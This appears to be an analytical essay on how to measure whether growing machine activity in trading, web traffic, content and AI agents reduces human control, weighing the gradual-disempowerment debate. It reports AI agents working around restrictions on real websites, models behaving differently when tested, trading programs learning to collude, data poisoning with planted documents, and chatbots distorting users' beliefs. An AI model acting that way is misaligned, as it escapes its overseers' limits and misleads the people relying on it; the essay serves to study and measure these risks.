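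People don't always gain control when a site blocks a bot. When Amazon blocks a shopper's agent, Amazon gains control over how its store is used, but the shopper loses some control over how to shop. A newspaper blocking a training crawler is different, because the crawler isn't acting for one of the newspaper's readers.

### When a single request matters

The last of the four tests is what would change if the bots made different choices. For a large part of crawling, almost nothing would. PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations* reports that more than half of the crawl traffic from bots Cloudflare considers legitimate is spent fetching pages that haven't changed since the last visit. If crawlers could skip those visits, their operators would have the same information and websites would cost less to run.

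A request that submits a form, places an order or gets around a restriction can matter much more than one that fetches another copy of an unchanged page, but both count equally in traffic totals. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that the company's AI model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

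## Recognising when growing machine activity does reduce human control

The four tests check whether people can still direct and stop a machine, but they can miss a kind of control that Kulveit and colleagues think matters even more. They argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Institutions have also depended on human labour, so they have had to keep people alive, productive and fairly willing to cooperate.

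A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues trace public education and wider political rights partly to this need. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future run on AI labour to "rentier states", whose governments live on oil or similar income instead of taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The economy also depends on people. About 60% of US GDP goes to workers, who spend much of it, so companies earn money by making things that people want.

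Governments and companies would have less reason to care what people want if machines replaced taxpayers, soldiers and workers. This could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner told it to.

### Why activity shares matter after all

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. If a tenth of workers strike for a year, the government loses $8 billion. Later, machines do most of the work and taxes on wages bring in only $10 billion. The same strike now costs the government $1 billion, so workers have lost seven-eighths of their leverage even though the machines still follow instructions.

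On this argument, a growing machine share of the work can reduce people's leverage even if the machines' control share is zero. This applies only to work that people could usefully refuse to do. People have not won concessions from governments by refusing to open web pages, so bots' share of page requests is weak evidence about leverage. The trading share is also weak evidence, because investors' leverage comes mainly from owning the money.

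Machine-written content is more relevant to human control. Kulveit and colleagues point out that ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limited how much harm an ideology could do to its own followers before it died out. AI systems could keep spreading a harmful ideology after people had stopped.

People can also lose control before machines' share of activity rises. If a company could replace its staff with software next week, the staff have already lost most of their bargaining power, even though software does none of the work yet. Conversely, if machines do 95% of the tasks but nothing works without the people who do the other 5%, those people may have more leverage than before.

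### Replies to the participation argument

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, accepts parts of the argument but doubts that everyone would lose power, because people would still own the machines. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people's hands, unless the AI systems are misaligned and pursue aims their developers or users didn't want.

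Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution doesn't solve the problem but moves it, because citizens who live on machine-produced wealth handed out by the state depend on the state, while the state no longer depends on them. Ownership has the same weakness, since property rights are worth little unless a state enforces them. For someone who owns nothing and has no job, it may not matter much whether power went to machines or to a few hundred shareholders.

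Davidson also objects that handing decisions to AI needn't be a loss. Aligned AI might be less selfish and more competent than people, and so "increase our effective control of the situation". This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a boss gains by delegating to a subordinate who knows more and wants the same things. If a person's own choices achieve what they want 60% of the time and an AI adviser's achieve it 90% of the time, the person gets their way more often by delegating. But if the adviser's success rate later fell to 50%, this would be hard to notice, especially for someone who has stopped making such choices.

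Davidson also thinks people can respond to these problems as they appear. A gradual loss of influence gives people time to study it, with AI's help, whereas a coup may be over before anyone can resist it. Zvi Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expecting any company or government that keeps people in charge of decisions to lose to rivals that don't. Seeing the problem wouldn't be enough, because people would have to agree to stop together.

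Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that worsens the loss of human control, leaving out people who organise against it and large social conflicts that could slow or reverse it. This is a fair criticism of a scenario in which society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. However, strikes and protests work partly because institutions need the people taking part, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that leverage to shrink.

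How easily people can reverse course is therefore crucial. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By that standard, a society that delegates nearly everything but could take it back isn't permanently disempowered. The mechanisms below can make control harder to take back, sometimes without anyone noticing.

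### Loss of skill and attention

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, and leave a person to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. When something does go wrong, taking over requires more skill than routine work, yet the person now gets less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

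When machines handle a high share of the activity, people directly lose practice at it. If a person used to handle 1,000 cases a year and software now handles 99% of them, the person gets practice on only ten.

Later evidence suggests that some skills fade much more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. These results are worrying because supervision depends more on that kind of thinking than on manual skill.

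Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in procedures they did without it. The study compared different patients at different times, so AI may not have caused the whole fall, but a drop of a fifth within months is large.

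*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies the same reasoning to government. It argues that as officials delegate more, they become less able to do the work themselves, and eventually they can't challenge the machine's decisions. This is an argument about the future rather than evidence, and the outcome isn't inevitable. Airlines, for example, already maintain pilots' skills by making them practise in simulators for emergencies they may never face.

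The best way to detect this loss of control is to switch the machine off and see how well people cope. For instance, a hospital could have its doctors do some procedures unaided every month. If a firm is afraid to run its pricing desk without software for a day, its staff have probably lost much of their ability to override it, even if written procedures give them that power.

### Speed beyond human reaction

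When news changes what a share is worth, market makers' existing offers are briefly wrong, and the first trader to reach the exchange can profit from them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of research on trading rules, describes measurements of these races on the London Stock Exchange. They last microseconds (millionths of a second) and account for a substantial share of trading. A person needs roughly 200,000 microseconds to react to a signal, so nobody could approve the trades individually.

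People can still stop such a program, but they may do so too late. Roughly:

harm before the stop = harm per minute × minutes needed to notice, decide and act

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. A program losing money ten times as fast would reach the same total in four and a half minutes, much less time than Citigroup's trader took to notice a problem in 2022.

Exchanges can partly choose how fast trading is, however. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which reduces the advantage of being fastest. An exchange can go further and collect orders for a short interval, then fill them all at one price. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions like this every 25 seconds, had shortened the interval to five seconds by 2014, and switched to continuous trading in 2020. Aldridge cites research finding that prices then became more accurate and trading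 easier in the shares of small and medium-sized companies, although individual investors in smaller stocks lost more to faster traders.

Taiwan's exchange could choose how fast its market ran, and it chose a faster market for measurable benefits. A trading firm has much less choice, because if it slows down alone, faster rivals will profit from its outdated prices. Competition can therefore take away a firm's control over its own speed while regulators and exchanges keep control over the market's speed.

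Growing machine activity is more worrying if the time in which people could undo the harm falls below the time they need to notice it. A rising number of trades per second isn't a reliable sign of lost control. On the evening of the Flash Crash, exchanges corrected some of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades, so people had hours rather than seconds to act. If an AI agent deletes the only copy of a file, people can't undo the harm afterwards.

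### Programs that learn to collude

Programs can also jointly produce an outcome that none of them was asked to produce. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested this in a simulated market.

Two trading programs learn what an asset is really worth before the rest of the market does. Both want to buy if it is cheap, but their buying pushes up the price. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price and each unit bought raises the price by $1:

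| | Each program's order | Rise in price | Each program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 units | $8 | $16 |
| Both hold back | 3 units | $6 | $18 |
| One holds back, one doesn't | 3 and 4 units | $7 | $15 and $20 |

Both traders earn more if they hold back, but each could then gain by buying more. Human traders might solve this by secretly agreeing to limit their orders, which would be illegal.

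The simulated programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. They used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table that listed every situation it could recognise and estimated how much each possible order would earn. A situation consisted of the asset's current value, its previous value and the previous price. With ten values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, the table had 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program blended the result into the relevant entry:

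new estimate = 99% of the old estimate + 1% of the latest result

The latest result included the profit from the trade and an estimate of future profits. At first the programs often tried orders at random, but later they nearly always chose the order with the highest estimate.

Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until both programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds. When others did little random trading, the programs got about three-quarters of the way from full competition to a perfect cartel. Their profits were about 10% higher than if they had competed.

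The two trading programs held back because they had learned a kind of punishment. When the researchers pushed the price slightly off course, the programs didn't react. After a larger push, which looked as if one of them had traded too much, both traded aggressively in the next round and much less aggressively in the round after that. When the researchers hid the previous price, so that the programs couldn't detect excessive trading, the extra profit disappeared. This is good evidence that the punishment caused the collusion.

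In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs colluded instead because of a flaw in how they learned. When a large order lost money through bad luck, the program gave it such a low estimate that it rarely placed such an order again, so it never corrected the estimate. When a large order did well through good luck, the program kept trying it until the estimate fell to a realistic level. Both programs therefore became too cautious, which happened to benefit them both. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Whichever way the programs came to collude, prices became less accurate and other investors found it harder to trade.

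Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, reasonably objects to the word "collusion", since the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. But other investors lose the same money whatever the behaviour is called, and a regulator who looks only for secret messages will miss it.

The long learning time is a better reason for doubt. The programs needed 20 million to 50 billion rounds, and at one round a minute, even 20 million would take 38 years. But firms can train programs in simulated markets first, and other methods learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two companies setting prices for their products and found that more modern algorithms could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about five weeks at one a minute. In 36% of simulations, the algorithms learned punishments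 strong enough to make cheating unprofitable.

Later simulations suggest that programs might do something more harmful than hold back. In slides for a central bankers' conference, Goldstein (2026) describes programs that plan ahead and learned to buy together until they created a bubble, then sell together, which caused a crash. The Star's *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) quotes Goldstein calling this "potentially more disturbing" than the earlier result. The slides also mention theoretical work suggesting that human traders may still have an advantage over AI in many cases.

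All of this evidence comes from simulations with very few traders. The earlier study found less collusion when the number of informed programs was larger, and real markets have many. Warning signs in a real market would include rival firms' programs all trading more cautiously after a firm adopts learning software, then all trading aggressively whenever the price moves by more than a certain amount. A regulator could test for collusion by running the firms' programs together in a simulator and hiding past prices from them, as the researchers did.

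The firms' owners could switch off these programs at any time, but they would have little reason to, because the programs are making them money. The other investors and the regulators have lost control here, because they want a competitive market and no longer have one.

### Similar models acting alike

Collusion requires programs to respond to one another, but programs can also cause trouble by responding to the same event in the same way. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could make market swings worse if they react similarly to the same triggers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, gave a similar warning in November 2024 about firms relying on the same models and data.

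Even a weak tendency to act alike can matter. Suppose each of *n* programs typically moves $1 million into or out of the market, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*. Their typical combined movement, in millions of dollars, is:

√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For 100 programs with no correlation, this comes to $10 million. It rises to $33 million if the correlation is only 0.1, and to $100 million if they all act identically.

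An experiment in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the number of firms using the same AI model is a poor guide to this risk. The experiment simulated investors deciding whether to take their money out of a fund. If too many leave a weak fund, it collapses and those who stayed lose everything.

Investors using Q-learning all took their money out, even when the fund was healthy. During training, staying had sometimes ended in a total loss, while leaving always paid something, so the programs learned to leave. Investors using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, never left a healthy fund. But when the fund's condition was middling, they disagreed about what the others would do, despite being identical models with identical instructions.

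Programs can therefore react the same way in a panic without sharing a model, and even copies of one model can make different decisions. When the researchers gave each LLM a slightly different private estimate of the fund's health, the LLMs' decisions surprisingly became more alike.

Regulators need to see how programs behave together under stress. Breeden says the Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of AI agents lead to herding. A clear sign of herding would be that firms' trades look unrelated on quiet days but all go the same way in a simulated crisis.

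### Influence on what others rely on

A machine can also gain influence because people use what it produces. For example, orders from high-frequency trading (HFT) firms help set the prices that everyone else sees. Economists use the term "price discovery" for the process by which new information gets into prices.

In a 2019 study of Canadian shares, Jonathan Brogaard, Terrence Hendershott and Ryan Riordan found that high-frequency trading (HFT) firms placed most limit orders, which are offers to trade at a stated price or better, and that these firms' limit orders provided most of the price discovery. An earlier study, which Aldridge summarises, found that HFT firms tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, so their influence seems to make prices more accurate overall.

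HFT's contribution to price discovery is a better indicator of influence than its share of trades, but it still doesn't measure HFT's share of control. The 2019 study found that faster reactions to public information partly explained HFT firms' advantage. If a company announces poor results and a program lowers the price a millisecond before anyone else would have, the program has contributed to price discovery but has hardly changed the price. It would have much more control if it could keep the price wrong for a month.

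However, because other traders rely on these prices, mistakes in them are more serious. Aldridge cites an ESMA review of auctions that some European venues run during the day, which found that 99.9% of orders were tied to prices set elsewhere. A bad price on the main market would pass straight into these auctions. HFT firms also contributed less to price discovery when the Canadian market was volatile, so traders may lose some of their usual guidance when they most need it.

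Text can gain influence in a similar way if chatbots find it in a search or learn from it in training. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from other sources. It had few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and some cited the network's websites.

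Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower figure later that year. The four chatbots they tested repeated false claims in 5% of answers and cited the Pravda network in 8%, mainly on questions that reliable sources hadn't covered. This suggests that mass-produced text has the most influence on topics with few other sources. Ten new pages about an obscure village could change a chatbot's answers more than a thousand about a well-known war.

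Text can influence a model's training even if it makes up a tiny share of the data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. Small and large models needed about the same number of documents, which made up about 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model tested. The researchers deliberately chose a harmless effect, and more difficult attacks might need more documents.

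Kulveit and colleagues describe a case in which a chatbot's character spread to later models by accident. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody or hostile. People posted its conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies can now adopt a Sydney-like character after a few lines of prompting. People did most of the spreading, so this didn't require a large volume of machine-written text.

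In all these cases, the share of web pages written by AI is a poor guide to AI's influence. A more direct test is to ask a chatbot the same questions with and without a set of suspect pages in its search results. If the answers change, the pages are influencing the chatbot, even if no person has read them.

### Does the record of simple algorithms carry over to AI agents?

So far people have kept fairly good control of trading algorithms, but most of those algorithms follow fixed rules. Anand and colleagues state that algorithms based on machine learning already account for 60–70% of share trading in the US and other large markets. If that were true, the past few years would show how well people control AI trading. But the figure looks very much like the old estimate for algorithmic trading of all kinds. It is also hard to reconcile with Breeden's account that trading firms mostly use autonomous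 AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

Some safeguards, such as price bands and brokers' credit limits, should work on AI agents as well as on simple programs. They apply whether a person or a program placed the order, and they don't depend on anyone understanding why the program acted.

Testing is much less reliable for AI agents than for simple trading programs. A program that splits an order into smaller ones works in one way, which engineers can check. An AI agent chooses its own steps and may choose different ones the next time. If an agent completes 300 test errands without a serious mistake, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 1% (at the 95% confidence level). At 10,000 errands a day, that could mean 100 serious mistakes. The estimate also assumes that the test errands resemble the real ones, and Breeden notes evidence that some models behave differently when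 tested.

An agent may also find a way around a limit. The faulty program at Knight Capital did enormous damage, but it could only keep sending orders through the server it ran on, while an agent with a web browser and a payment card has many more options. In most of the cases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Limiting one route therefore protects much less than limiting everything the agent can spend or change.

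Breeden says that having a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions is "unlikely to be realistic", and suggests that market-wide kill switches might be necessary. The record of simple algorithms is thus encouraging evidence for hard limits at the points where agents act on the world, but it provides little evidence about what happens before those points.

### The best case on each side

People who doubt that rising machine activity threatens human control can point to the US stock market, where algorithms have done much of the trading for more than 15 years and people still own the shares, write the rules and shut down faulty programs. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response Mowshowitz quotes, adds that humanity was never collectively in control of events. Cowen expects competing AI systems to check one another, much as competing companies and countries do now.

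Davidson argues that aligned AI could leave everyone powerless only if the leaders of the few companies and governments ahead in AI let it happen. If alignment works, these leaders will have honest and very capable AI advisers who can warn them that they are about to lose power. They would have strong reason to listen, and few enough rivals to strike a deal with. Davidson guesses that this outcome is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

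The strongest argument for worry applies even if the machines are obedient and the leaders sensible. A company lets an AI system make more of its decisions because the results are better, and its rivals do the same to keep up. After some years its staff can't do the work themselves, and going back would bankrupt it. Mowshowitz argues that checks and balances wouldn't help, because AI systems that compete with one another have no particular reason to protect people, just as checks and balances among humans don't serve the interests of monkeys.

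Davidson also sketches how leaders and voters might ignore the warnings. People could come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the long-term risks. Companies would sell them these systems, and the minority who insisted on honest advice would own a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson found this story more convincing than expected, though still less likely than the other dangers.

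The sceptics are probably right about trading as it works today. Its failures have been sudden, expensive and easy to see, so people have had the motive and the information to fix them. It is much less clear that people would respond as well to a slow loss of skill or leverage. No single day's losses would force them to act, and by the time they wanted to take the work back, they might have forgotten how to do it.

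## Choosing measures that follow control more closely

To detect a gradual loss of human influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of unsupervised AI spending, and the share of widely consumed content created mainly by people. They admit that this is difficult, partly because there is often no outside reference point for judging how well an economy or a culture serves people.

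Three of these four measures are activity shares with a qualifier ("major", "unsupervised" or "widely consumed") to leave out events that have little to do with control.

### What the qualifiers do

AI's share of GDP has no qualifier and is the furthest from control. Kulveit and colleagues want it counted separately from labour and capital. At present, if a law firm replaces ten clerks with AI, the clerks' wages become profit for the law firm and revenue for an AI company, and the national accounts don't record that AI caused the change. Statisticians would need companies to report how much of their output came from AI, and a rule for dividing the value of a contract between the lawyer and the chatbot that wrote it. The result would help in judging people's leverage, since it would show how much the economy still needs their work, but it wouldn't show who directs the AI.

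**"Major" decisions.** Suppose a supermarket chain's software sets a million prices a year, while its managers make 50 decisions about opening stores, closing stores and hiring executives. Software makes 99.995% of all decisions but none of the 50 major ones. If the managers then let AI decide 20 of the 50, software's share of all decisions rises only to 99.997%, but its share of major decisions rises from zero to 40%.

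It is harder to establish that AI "mainly" made a decision. The minutes of a meeting will look the same whether a manager studied an AI system's recommendation for a week or approved it without reading it. To find out, a company could take a random sample of decisions and have managers write down their own choice before they see the AI's. If the two often differ in the sample, but managers approve nearly everything the AI proposes the rest of the time, the AI is making most of the decisions.

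Counting only major decisions misses small choices that add up. The million prices may matter more to shoppers than any one store. It would make sense to treat the whole pricing policy as one major decision and ask who made it.

**"Unsupervised" spending** counts money rather than clicks and leaves out purchases that a person approved. Suppose a company's AI agents spend $1 million. Staff approve $900,000 of it item by item, $90,000 comes out of a fixed monthly budget, and $10,000 has neither approval nor a limit. Unsupervised spending is then $10,000 if a budget counts as supervision and $100,000 if it doesn't.

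Payment companies could collect this figure if every agent's payment carried a record of who had approved it and how. But a company that wanted to look well supervised could pay someone to click "approve" without checking. Citigroup's trader clicked past a list of 711 warnings, so a click is poor evidence of careful review. The record would be more useful if it included how often people refused approval.

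**"Widely consumed" content.** If AI writes 500 of 1,000 new articles, and each AI article gets 20 readers while each human article gets 980, AI accounts for half of the articles but 2% of the reading. To measure AI's share of reading, someone would have to run a detector on each page and match the result with the page's human visits. Deezer can do something similar for music because it detects AI tracks and counts streams.

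A measure of what people read would still miss obscure pages that influence chatbots' answers. It would also miss software that chooses which human-written articles people see.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. This measure seems much weaker, because legislators were writing laws that were hard to understand long before they used AI.

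### Looking for lost control in conversations

Researchers can also look for people losing control over their own beliefs and choices. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

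The study treats people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might submit a public comment written for them by an AI model without noticing that the comment takes a different position.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user truly valued, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory, declared a user's partner a narcissist, or wrote intimate messages for the user to send word for word.

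One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening step also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

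Claude had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the rates for value judgements and actions were lower. At 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

They also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude wrote and regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

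About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, as did about 5% of those on health and less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, so anyone who judged Claude's influence by volume would look first at a subject where this risk was low.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of control, and a company that trained its models to earn good ratings might make the problem worse.

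The study is good evidence about one kind of control in one company's product. But it examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow how one person's reliance on Claude developed over months. It also doesn't treat losing a skill as disempowerment in itself, so someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS device doesn't count as disempowered. People could score perfectly even if their government ignored them, because the study doesn't measure influence over institutions.

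### An index of power

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a measure for society as a whole. It builds on Dahl's work and describes A's power over B in six parts: A's resources, A's means of using them, the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect, how much A changes the chance of each action, the costs to A, and the costs to B.

Google's power over a newspaper fits this scheme well. Google's resource is its search audience, and its means is deciding which pages to list. It can affect whether the newspaper lets Googlebot crawl its site, and it makes this very likely because the newspaper would lose many of its readers if it refused.

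The index would start with four groups: technology companies, governments, academia and civil society. That gives 12 one-way relationships and 72 entries, and splitting technology companies into giants and start-ups would add more of both. To choose what to measure, experts from all four groups would answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own, repeating this until the answers settled.

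The index has been designed but has no data yet. Its designers expect to find that technology companies are gaining power over the other groups, but they warn that the six parts may not be comparable, which is a good reason not to combine them into one score.

The index also defines power as a relation between human actors. If a technology company's executives started approving whatever an AI system proposed, the index would still attribute the power to the company. The index would be more useful for checking Davidson's worry that AI will concentrate power in a few people's hands than for detecting a transfer of power to AI systems.

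### Weighing activity by money

The PitchBook estimate that Osmonbekov reported in July 2026 is an attempt to measure agents' economic weight. The estimate is about 1% of $20 trillion, or $200 billion of work. The same article gives far higher shares for some kinds of activity. For example, the payments company Stripe reports that agents send 70% of the commands that fetch data through its API, but these commands retrieve information rather than make payments.

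PitchBook's 1% is uncertain because its $20 trillion denominator is a judgement about what work people could plausibly hand over to agents. If the right figure were $10 trillion, the same $200 billion would be 2%. The share could also stay at 1% while agents' work doubled, if better agents also doubled the work people could give them.

Forsy, a start-up, estimates that agents produce $36 billion of economic value a year, less than a fifth of what PitchBook's figures imply. The two measure slightly different things, because an agent may add only part of the value of the work that passes through it. Forsy's figure is less than 0.04% of world output, which is over $100 trillion a year. Both estimates suggest that agents play a small part in the economy, but neither is precise enough to show whether that part grew by 10% or 50% last year.

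Even exact dollar figures would be an imperfect guide to control. An agent can pay $1 billion in wages from a fixed list without deciding anything, while another that moves no money may change several people's lives by choosing which ten of 100 job applicants get an interview.

### A worked case: AI and shareholder votes

Most shareholders, including fund managers, vote by proxy on directors, mergers and executive pay, meaning they instruct someone else to cast the vote. Large fund managers vote at thousands of meetings, and many rely on recommendations from two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis.

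In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm decided to stop using proxy advisers for US votes, according to a memo described in Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). It replaced them with an in-house AI platform called Proxy IQ. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* that JPMorgan would use the platform to manage voting, analyse data for more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers.

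*Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) puts the client assets at more than $7 trillion, while ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* puts them at more than $4.5 trillion. Only part of either sum is in US shares, but the votes attached to those shares are still valuable.

If each meeting has ten items to vote on, Proxy IQ handles 30,000 votes a year, which is tiny compared with the over 4 million trades Knight Capital's faulty server made in 45 minutes. AI could decide all of JPMorgan's votes without visibly changing the machine share of trading.

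People at JPMorgan set the platform's aim, since they run it and can choose what it looks for in a director or a pay plan. Fund managers with authority to vote must do so in their clients' best interest, according to the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. But JPMorgan also sells banking services to large companies, which might give it a reason to please their executives. The SEC once suggested that managers could avoid such conflicts by leaving votes to outside advisers, as its head of investment management, Brian Daly, recalled in a speech reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026). Bringing the votes in-house weakens that protection, whether or not JPMorgan uses AI.

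**Who can stop or replace it?** Portfolio managers can presumably reject a recommendation, and JPMorgan could hire an outside adviser again. But a vote is hard to undo once the meeting is over, so people have to check beforehand. In the same speech, Daly recommended AI agents for this work, provided that people review the output. Daly also remarked on how much effort it takes to override a default. That comment was about managers who follow proxy advisers, but it also applies to managers who follow software.

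Checking all 30,000 votes at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about ten people working full-time for three months. A firm of JPMorgan's size can easily afford that, so if nobody checks the votes, it is because JPMorgan chose not to.

**Who keeps the proceeds and the rights?** The clients keep the dividends, and Proxy IQ owns no shares. This is only mildly reassuring, because Daly complained that the advisory firms had gained influence over companies without buying any shares either.

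**What would change if the machine's choices changed?** Usually nothing would, because one asset manager rarely decides the result. If JPMorgan has 2% of the votes at a company and switches sides, the margin moves by four percentage points, which matters only in a close contest. Suppose Proxy IQ recommends something a careful manager would reject in 5% of the 30,000 votes, and JPMorgan's managers miss four-fifths of these mistakes. JPMorgan then casts 1,200 votes it shouldn't have. If 1% of those are in contests close enough to flip, AI changes 12 results a year. These rates are invented. Even 12 results could matter a great deal if one were a large merger.

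The number would rise if several big managers used tools built on the same AI model and made the same mistakes. Managers who together held 20% of the votes could overturn a margin of almost 40 points. But many managers already followed the same two advisers, so switching to in-house tools might make their votes more varied.

On 1 December 2026 the SEC issued its new guidance, which confirms that managers of index funds and similar funds can agree with their clients not to vote. If the holders of a quarter of a company's votes stopped voting, JPMorgan's share of the votes cast would rise from 2% to 2.7%, and any mistakes by Proxy IQ would matter more.

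Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, describes two other options in the guidance. One is mirror voting, in which a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as a company's other shareholders. A program that did this would cast millions of votes and hardly ever change a result, like Dahl's chameleon senator.

The other option, pass-through voting, lets a fund's investors choose a voting policy. By July 2026, 507,000 investors with $151.3 billion were taking part in Vanguard's version, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier. A single policy choice can decide votes at hundreds of companies, so the fan-out is high, but the investors set the aim. By assets, 38% of the choices were for a policy aligned with company boards.

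JPMorgan's votes therefore seem to be under human control, although Proxy IQ may have real authority over the routine ones. That conclusion would change if Proxy IQ's recommendations automatically became votes unless a manager objected, and managers rarely objected even though they would have chosen differently on their own. It would be stronger if managers regularly overruled the tool in close contests. US funds must publish their votes every year, so outsiders can compare JPMorgan's record before and after the switch, but they would need its internal records to tell whether any difference came from the AI or from a policy change that people chose.

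### Better figures for the three activities

| | Usual figure | A better one | Does anyone collect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Algorithms' share of US trading volume (60–73%) | Share of invested money for which software picks the investments without a person's approval | No public count, though firms have many of the records |
| Web traffic | Bots' share of page requests (57.5%) | Money that agents spend without a person's approval | No public count, though payment companies could start one |
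| Content | AI's share of new English articles (49.9%) | AI's share of the time people spend reading, watching and listening | Partly: Deezer publishes AI's share of music streams, but there is no equivalent for articles |
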